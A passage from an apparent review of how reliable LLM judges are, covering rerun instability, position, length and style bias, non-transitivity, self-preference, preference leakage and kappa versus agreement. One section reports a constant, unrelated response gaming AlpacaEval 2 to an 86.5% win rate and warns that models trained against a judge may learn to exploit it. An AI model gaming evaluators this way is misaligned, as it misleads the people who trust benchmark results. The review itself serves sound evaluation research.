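| Slight changes in emphasis | Probably comparison | Pan and colleagues: win rates of 55–65%, but R² below 0.03 for scores | The two measures aren't equivalent |
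| Creative writing, weak judge | Comparison, slightly | Zhao and colleagues: about 55% accuracy against 51% for pieces one point apart | Unstable estimate for scores |
| Relevance of mathematics problems | No clear difference | Georgiev and colleagues: 78.0% agreement for comparison, 75.0% for scores | Only 200 examples |
| Losing answer rewritten in a more appealing style | Scores | Tripathi and colleagues: 9% of preferences flipped, against 35% | No neutral rewrite; rounding may hide small changes |
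| Checkable fault hidden by an assertive tone | Scores | Tripathi and colleagues: accuracy stayed stable for scores and fell for comparison | Formatting instructions only |
| GPT-4o with averaged outputs | Comparison, slightly | Wang and colleagues: 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench, against 88.0% | Needs access to the judge's probabilities |
| Judges with 7–8 billion parameters | Scores, in most cases | Wang and colleagues: scores led choices by 5 to 8 points on RewardBench | Scoring both answers together sometimes did better |
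| Ranking conference papers | Equal for order; scores cheaper | Huang and Zhou: rank correlations of 0.42 for scores and 0.41 for comparison | Both formats judged papers poorly |
| Awarding marks under a rubric | Scores, because comparison gives no mark | *RealMath-Eval*: at most 38% exact agreement on students' work | No pairwise test |

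## Experiments that change one thing and watch the verdict

The distractor experiment changed one feature of an answer and counted how many verdicts flipped. Other researchers have kept the answers fixed and changed the judge's instructions, the order of the answers, the baseline or the judge itself. Some reran the judge without changing anything. These reruns help interpret all the other experiments, because if 20% of verdicts change on a rerun, a new instruction that also changes 20% has had little effect.

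### Changing nothing

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature zero, a judge should always choose the most likely word and so give the same verdict every time, but commercial services don't guarantee this. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests that verdicts can still differ because rounding errors vary with the other requests a server is handling, but did not test this or any other cause.

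Yorke measured the effect on 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. The answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, stayed the same throughout. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders at temperature zero, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a loss or a tie. Three unchanged runs on the same day gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two of these runs.

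The win rate hardly moved because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most moved into or out of a tie, which changes the score by half a win. At half a win each, 105 changes in the same direction would have moved the win rate by nearly 11 points, but a net change of seven moves it by only 0.7. If each change were equally likely to favour either model, the typical imbalance would be about √105, or 10 prompts, so an imbalance of seven is unsurprising. Using more prompts would make the win rate more stable but wouldn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

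Verdicts changed most often when the two answers were close. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge favoured one answer. When the judge ran again, the outcome changed for 43% of prompts with an exact tie in that separate run, compared with about 5% of those with the two largest margins.

This instability does little harm when a paper reports only a win rate. It matters more when individual verdicts become training labels for DPO, or when a judge picks one answer to show a user or flags one for a safety review. It can also change rankings on a crowded leaderboard. With Arena-Hard's own scoring, the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

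Other judges are more consistent. Ayyagari had four judges repeat their verdicts on ten models ten times, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs, although some adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. With the less stable Sonnet judges, the set of models in the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

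Yorke offers several reasons for the higher rate of 21.2%. The two models were closely matched, so many prompts were close calls, and each outcome combined two verdicts. The judge also wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may matter most. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote can make verdicts more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1, which allows random variation. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. This figure isn't directly comparable with Yorke's, because when 14% of the verdicts on a pair are in the minority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time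 on average. The sample is small, and some of the variation may come from position bias, because the order of the answers also changed at random.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) took majority votes from repeated runs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Extra votes improved accuracy only slightly because the model mostly repeated the same mistakes.

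### Changing the instructions

Yorke also tested seven other versions of the judge's instructions on the same answers. The table shows the three that changed only one thing. Its last column subtracts the rate at which outcomes changed on a rerun with the same instructions, averaged over the original and changed versions.

| Change to the instructions | Change in total score | Prompts with a different outcome | Difference from unchanged reruns |
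|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the task is coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | +3.8 points |
| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.5 | 26.9% | +6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | +28.2 points |

Putting accuracy first changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but barely changed the total. Most of those outcomes would probably have changed without any new instruction. A study without a rerun could not have shown this. The coding description was false for the 247 mathematics prompts, and its effect on the coding prompts was too small to distinguish from zero.

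Dropping the reasoning had a much larger effect, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the reasoning itself. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs of the eight versions.

Replacing the judge can have a similarly hidden effect. In an earlier set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same total as GPT-4.1, but 38.3% of the outcomes differed, about twice the rate between two runs of GPT-4.1. Two judges can therefore give a model the same win rate but count different answers as wins. The study has no human labels for most of the prompts, so it can't show which judge or set of instructions was more accurate.

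### Swapping the answers

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. A judge that considers only quality should choose the same answer both times, while one that always prefers whichever answer comes first will reverse its verdict on every pair.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. Random errors alone can't explain these rates. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

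Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that newer and larger models usually do better. The table shows four of the judges on MT-Bench. A lean of 19.2 points means that answers in one position won 69.2% of comparisons instead of 50%. Reliability on reruns is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Lean towards one position | Verdicts changed by swapping | Reliability on reruns |
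|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3 points | 13.7% | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 0.977 |

Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Rerunning a judge doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. GPT-5.4 mini changed slightly more verdicts than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the answers were swapped. But it hardly favoured either position overall and was less stable on reruns, so many of its changes were probably due to ordinary instability.

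Swapping matters more when the questions are difficult for the judge. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. The average share of verdicts that changed rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o mini it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%.

The usual remedy is to average the judgements from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so A still wins despite the judge's strong preference for the first position. But if the judge returns only the name of the winner, A wins once and loses once, and averaging produces a tie, which removes the advantage of coming first but also loses the judge's slight preference for A.

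Preferences that become ties push win rates towards 50%. If 55.4% of pairs become ties and each counts as half a win, a model that wins all the others has a win rate of only 72.3%. Averaging over both answer orders is therefore enough to stop position bias from favouring one model, but it may leave a weak judge with few clear verdicts.

### Length

The early evidence of length bias was strong. In 2024, telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in detail instead of concisely nearly tripled its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which led to length control. Norman and colleagues cite research from the same period showing that length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variation in judgements. If one feature accounted for all of that, its correlation with the verdict would be at least 0.45.

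Their own result is very different. For each of the 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical problem, but warn that they used only one pairwise prompt and limited or switched off the built-in reasoning of several models.

Better judges may account for some of the change, but the experiments also measured different things. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers probably contained more useful information as well as more words, so some of their advantage may have been deserved. A correlation across existing answers is hard to interpret because the answers differ in many ways besides length. If some long answers are thorough and others ramble, their effects on the correlation can cancel out.

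The new correlations are also suspiciously small. If length had no effect, chance would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons, but most of the 21 figures are below 0.005. The 21 results aren't independent, because the judges saw the same answers, but the calculation may still be masking an effect, for example through the way it combines the two answer orders.

Adding words without adding information is a cleaner test of length bias. Yang and colleagues added the same generic, harmless text to answers from LLMBar and measured how much this padding influenced the judges. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. These figures aren't correlations, so they can't be compared directly with those of Norman and colleagues. But they suggest that length bias is smaller in stronger judges, but still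 present.

### Style against correctness

Length control doesn't help if a judge gives more weight to how an answer sounds than to whether it is right. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested for this bias on Arena-Hard-Auto. They had judges give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, then compared the resulting model rankings. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

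These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdict. The judge gave all the ratings itself, so a good overall impression may have raised its opinion of the style. The models with the best style may also have been the most correct. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers of one model, a version of Llama 3 8B, in a single respect at a time:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
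|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, lowered its scores far more for sarcasm than for a serious factual error. It may have missed many of the errors, though, because they are harder to spot than sarcasm without knowledge of the subject. The sarcasm was also a larger change, since it ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. The result still matters to anyone who uses the score, because a factual error lowers it only slightly, whether the judge misses the error or gives it little weight.

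Feuer and colleagues then asked whether higher scores went with better results on tests with known answers. They combined 19 such tests into three measures: world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The next table shows how each measure changed when they applied DPO to three models that had already learned to imitate good answers.

| Data used for the starting model | Arena-Hard score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
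|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose much more than any of the measured abilities, and world knowledge fell each time. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each model. The abstract's claim that judges' preferences don't correlate with these measures is too strong for this table, because the model with the largest gain in score also became clearly safer, and three models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. The results do show that a judge's score can rise a lot while knowledge falls.

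Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with mostly known answers. Human votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, so people's preferences also differed from these tests, though less than the judge's did. The later study of DPO settings by Mahadik and colleagues is not a replication, but it is consistent with these results, since the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was often a poor choice for other abilities.

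### A high score without an answer

A high benchmark score does not guarantee helpful responses. In an extreme case from 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported that a system that gave the same unrelated response to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

This is a serious problem for the benchmark's validity. A high win rate alone can't prove that a model answers questions well, and length control doesn't protect against deliberate manipulation. A leaderboard that accepts submissions from strangers needs a human review of the answers or some other check on them.

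The result is much weaker evidence against ordinary preference-learning papers. Their models write real answers to the prompts, and anyone who read a few outputs would notice a response that ignored the question. The result doesn't show that normal training produces such responses, or how much bias affects comparisons between two real answers. It is most relevant to methods that repeatedly train a model against the judge that later evaluates it, because the model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it.

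### Changing the baseline

Ranking models by their win rates against one baseline assumes that the judge's preferences are reasonably transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) tested this with prompts from AlpacaEval. For each prompt, they took three models' answers and checked whether the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A.

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, such cycles appeared on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. That is only slightly below the 25% expected if the judge tossed a coin for each comparison, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

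Position bias caused only some of the cycles. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles even on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of its three preferences. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, averaging its preferences over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. Averaging didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often close to 50%. Letting the judge declare a tie led to more cycles, and so did asking it to reason first.

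The problem was much smaller for whole models than for single prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and, after averaging both orders, found no three where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, though smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

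Such inconsistencies can change the ranking. The team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two. These figures may overstate the problem, because a move of one place counts as much as a move of ten. Models with nearly equal win rates would also sometimes swap places by chance, even if the judge were perfectly transitive.

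Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, with a Bradley–Terry model to combine the results. With length control, switching from a single baseline to the tournament raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's measure, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, a difference of about four of the 190 pairs. Adding length control to the single-baseline method had a much larger effect, raising the first correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%.

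A full tournament requires many comparisons, so the team also designed a smaller version that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes five opponents instead of 19 or 20, with nearly identical results. A full tournament is usually practical for a paper that compares only a few methods. Using two or three baselines would at least show whether the main result depends on the choice of baseline.

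*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher non-transitivity figure, 67.96%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt and measures the share of answers that belong to any cycle. This share can be high even when few groups of three answers form a cycle, because one cycle can involve many answers and a set of 14 answers contains 364 such groups. *ELSPR* also treats a verdict that changes after a swap as a tie, and ties can help complete a cycle. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

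Yu and colleagues then trained a small judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts after removing those that led to cycles. Compared with training on all the verdicts, this made the judge more consistent but evidently not much more accurate. The share fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, while agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### When the judge is related to the model

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers more highly than their quality deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues show how large this confusion between bias and quality can be. Their judges compared answers from the four model families but never their own answers, so the experiment tested whether judges favoured other models in their own family.

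We can test whether judges favour their own family by taking one family's answers and comparing how often the related judge and the three unrelated judges choose them. This is better than comparing how often a judge chooses its own family with how often it chooses the others, because the quality of the answers stays the same.

| Family | Chosen by related judge | Chosen by other judges | Better measure of preference | Obvious measure |
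|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the better measure, the two are equally biased. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers didn't reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed only moderately. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

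Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from related models. On average, they gave each token in that text about twice the probability they gave tokens in text from unrelated models. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since models in a family may share other preferences that also make their text predictable.

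*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on smaller Qwen models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with those of humans and unrelated judges, and found no significant own-family preference in any of three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards their own families.

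The last two studies used absolute scores, while the studies that found a preference used comparisons or rankings. Perhaps a slight preference for familiar text can decide a close comparison but is too weak to change a score. But the studies also used different judges and tasks, so the format may not explain the different results.

Preference leakage is less direct. A model trained on another model's answers or ratings picks up some of its tendencies, then gets a higher score from a judge with similar preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against one another.

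The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher and 40% with the other's, the score is 20%. Across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, it averaged 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%, so using a teacher as the judge doesn't always create a bias. The pattern was the same with a larger student model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

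The team then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also mattered. When the teachers only chose between existing answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. That is good news for preference-learning papers, but a score of 5.2% still corresponds to a win rate of 52.6% with one judge and 47.4% with the other. That five-point difference is larger than many of the gains new methods report over their closest rivals. Papers in which the judge also wrote some of the training answers, as GPT-4o did for Tsai and colleagues, may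 be at greater risk.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, because they did little or no better than guessing when asked whether a student had written an answer. The students did have distinctive styles, since a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove those styles lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

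Li and colleagues also tested remedies. They used human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 made mistakes in favour of its student models than against them. A different prompt didn't help, but correcting the judge's outputs with a separate set of examples reduced the gap from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Using an unrelated judge is simpler, but it can be hard to identify one because developers often don't disclose which models supplied their training data.

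## Studies that compare automatic judges with human labels

Papers often justify an automatic metric by pointing out that it agrees with people. This can mean the metric ranks models in much the same order as people do, or that its judge picks the same winner as a person in a single comparison. A judge can rank models well and still get many single comparisons wrong, because its errors partly cancel over hundreds of prompts.

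### Agreement on the ranking of models

Researchers usually check automatic rankings against Chatbot Arena, whose human votes have faults too. Dubois and colleagues compared it with AlpacaEval 2 on 38 models that appeared on both. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard varied widely, with length-controlled win rates from about 2% to 50%.

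Li and colleagues used a narrower set of 20 leading models, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B. They compared each benchmark with Chatbot Arena's votes on all English prompts, and again with its votes on hard English prompts after style control. The pair counts below follow from the Kendall correlations they report.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
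|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English votes: Spearman correlation | 0.932 | not reported | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| All English votes: pairs in the wrong order | 19 of 190 | not reported | 21 of 190 | 34 of 190 |
| Hard prompts, style-controlled votes: Spearman correlation | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| Hard prompts, style-controlled votes: pairs in the wrong order | 14 of 190 | 6 of 190 | 28 of 190 | 21 of 190 |

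The abstract of the Arena-Hard-Auto paper reports a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark's rankings and human preference rankings. The correlation is that high only when both rankings use style control and the human votes come from similarly hard prompts. Changing the comparison in this way also made AlpacaEval 2 look worse than MT-Bench.

The correlation also depends on the judge. On the same Arena-Hard prompts, it was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo, but 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Researchers who switch to a cheaper judge can't rely on the published correlation.

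### Why a high correlation says little about two similar models

Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is then one place away from its correct rank, and the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 20}{20\times 399} = 0.985$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The benchmark got all ten of these close comparisons wrong, yet its correlation is almost the same as Arena-Hard's best figure. With 38 models, the same mistakes would give 0.996.

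Preference-learning papers usually compare similar models, such as a model trained with DPO and the same model trained with a variant of DPO. If the true win rates of a varied set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and true win rates is 10/√(10² + 2²), or 0.98. Among models whose true win rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. The benchmark would rank two variants that are 1 point apart correctly about 64% of the time.

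Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries met this problem before LLM judges existed. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate a Pearson correlation, and discusses the alternative of counting how often a metric picks the better of two systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found very low correlations among systems of similar quality. The study had few pairs of similar systems, and perhaps too few human judgements to order them reliably, so it recommends reporting correlations for several sizes of gap between systems. Li and colleagues also warn that correlation may not show whether a benchmark separates similar models, such as checkpoints from one training run.

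Two variants of one model may be easier to compare than the calculation suggests. If they write in the same style, a judge that overrates that style will overrate both, and the error cancels out. But preference training often changes style, for example by making answers longer, and the error then affects the comparison.

### Both kinds of agreement on the same votes

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on Chatbot Arena votes for 55 models. Eight LLM judges each graded about 25,000 pairs of answers on six criteria, with each pair shown in both orders. The answer with the higher average score won.

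| | Range across the eight judges |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the human leaderboard | 0.87–0.98 |
| Same verdict as the voter, ties included | 44–49% |
| Same winner as the voter, when both chose one | 72–78% |
| Cohen's kappa for single votes | 0.15–0.23 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest kappa, 0.15, but its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.87. Each model appeared in roughly 900 comparisons, so a weak tendency to prefer the better model's answers was enough to produce a sensible ranking.

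Agreement depended on how close the answers were. When judge and voter both chose a winner, they agreed 53% of the time if the judge's scores were nearly equal and 85% if the scores differed by more than four points. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An average over all pairs therefore overstates how often a judge agrees with people about two similar models.

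The judges ranked the models better than they estimated the distances between them. Elo scores based on the wins and losses they assigned differed from the human scores by 46 points on average, mainly because strong models scored too high and weak models too low. Purely random errors would instead have pulled win rates towards 50%. Kargi and Salinas attribute the exaggerated gaps to counting narrow preferences as full wins. When they replaced each win with a probability based on the gap in scores, the average error fell to 18 Elo points, or about 2.6 percentage points of win rate between evenly matched models.

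They also calculated 90% intervals for a new model's human Elo score. Even with the best judge and the improved method, the typical interval was 74 points wide, which is equivalent to not knowing whether the model would win 45% or 55% of its comparisons with a given opponent.

### Agreement on single comparisons

The best-known figures for single comparisons are still those Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 81% comes from 479 pairs of votes. With ties included, there were 721 pairs, and experts agreed in 63% of them. These numbers imply that when at least one expert called a tie, the other did so only about a quarter of the time.

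GPT-4 did about as well when it scored answers one at a time and the answer with the higher score was taken as its preference. It agreed with people on 85% of 739 votes when ties were excluded and on 60% of 1,280 votes when they were included. The often-quoted 85% covers only cases in which neither the judge nor the person called a tie.

Norman and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs, including the reruns and swap tests described earlier. The judges assessed 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. Only MT-Bench tests agreement with ordinary human preferences, since JudgeBench labels show which answer is objectively correct. The table includes nine of the 21 judges.

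| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, ties excluded | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
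| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

The ranking of the judges changes a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of the movement in rank is due to chance, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, but Llama's fall is too large to explain that way. It picked the correct answer on about 66% of JudgeBench questions, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6.

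The difference between the benchmarks is clearest in the results for OpenAI's models. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench it stayed between 0.451 and 0.457 for all three. The newer judges were much better at recognising correct answers but no better at predicting which answer a person would prefer. GPT-5.4 judged with its built-in reasoning switched off, so its figures may understate what it can do.

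### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.5

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two raters each choose A over B half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 85%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70, or 70% of the possible improvement over chance.

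Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, because its three labels (A, B and tie) are balanced and chance agreement is about one-third. But with chance agreement of one-third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which would happen if both raters used one particular label, such as A, about 82% of the time.

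More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. By the paper's definition, the 85% excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If the three labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 implies about 65% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

A judge that never calls a tie would also produce roughly this result. Suppose people choose A in 40 comparisons, choose B in 40 and call 20 ties. If the judge matches 85% of the 80 clear preferences, it agrees with people on 68 of the 100 comparisons. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47.

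| Case | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two balanced labels, no ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Three balanced labels, if 85% included ties | 85% | 33% | 0.78 |
| Three balanced labels, agreement implied by a kappa of 0.48 | 65% | 33% | 0.48 |
| 20% human ties, judge never calls one | 68% | 40% | 0.47 |

Ties therefore account for roughly half of the 37-point gap between 85% and 0.48, and the correction for chance accounts for the rest. The estimate for ties ranges from 17 to 23 points, depending on how common they are and whether the calculation adds them before or after correcting for chance.

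RewardBench supports this explanation because its labels have no ties. With two balanced labels, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the rate of disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels, so its kappa should be about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure. But a kappa of 0.48 could come from a judge that often picks the wrong winner or from one that picks winners well but rarely calls a tie. The first problem matters much more in a paper that compares win rates. Reporting the share of ties, and agreement with and without them, would let readers tell which problem the judge has.

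Human agreement on the same task also helps to interpret kappa. The experts' 63% agreement in 2023 implies a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.45, so most of the 21 judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On a different set of 1,994 items, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators and 0.79 between GPT-4.1 and people. A kappa of 0.5, which is good on MT-Bench, would therefore be poor on that set.

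### When people disagree with each other

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A in every comparison. Two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore agree with experts more often than they agreed with each other without being a better judge. If experts agree on 81% of clear preferences, no judge can match a randomly chosen expert on more than about 89%. Most of the 21 judges scored 80–85%, which helps to explain why MT-Bench hardly separates them.

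In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why judges disagree. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Seven people did the same for 23 pairs and a small selection of attributes.

| | Agreement on the better answer | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people, all 23 pairs | 62.1% | 92.3% |
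| Seven people, 21 pairs on which models disagreed | 57.6% | 92.8% |
| 21 LLM judges, all pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 LLM judges, 11,524 pairs on which they disagreed | 49.8% | 84.3% |

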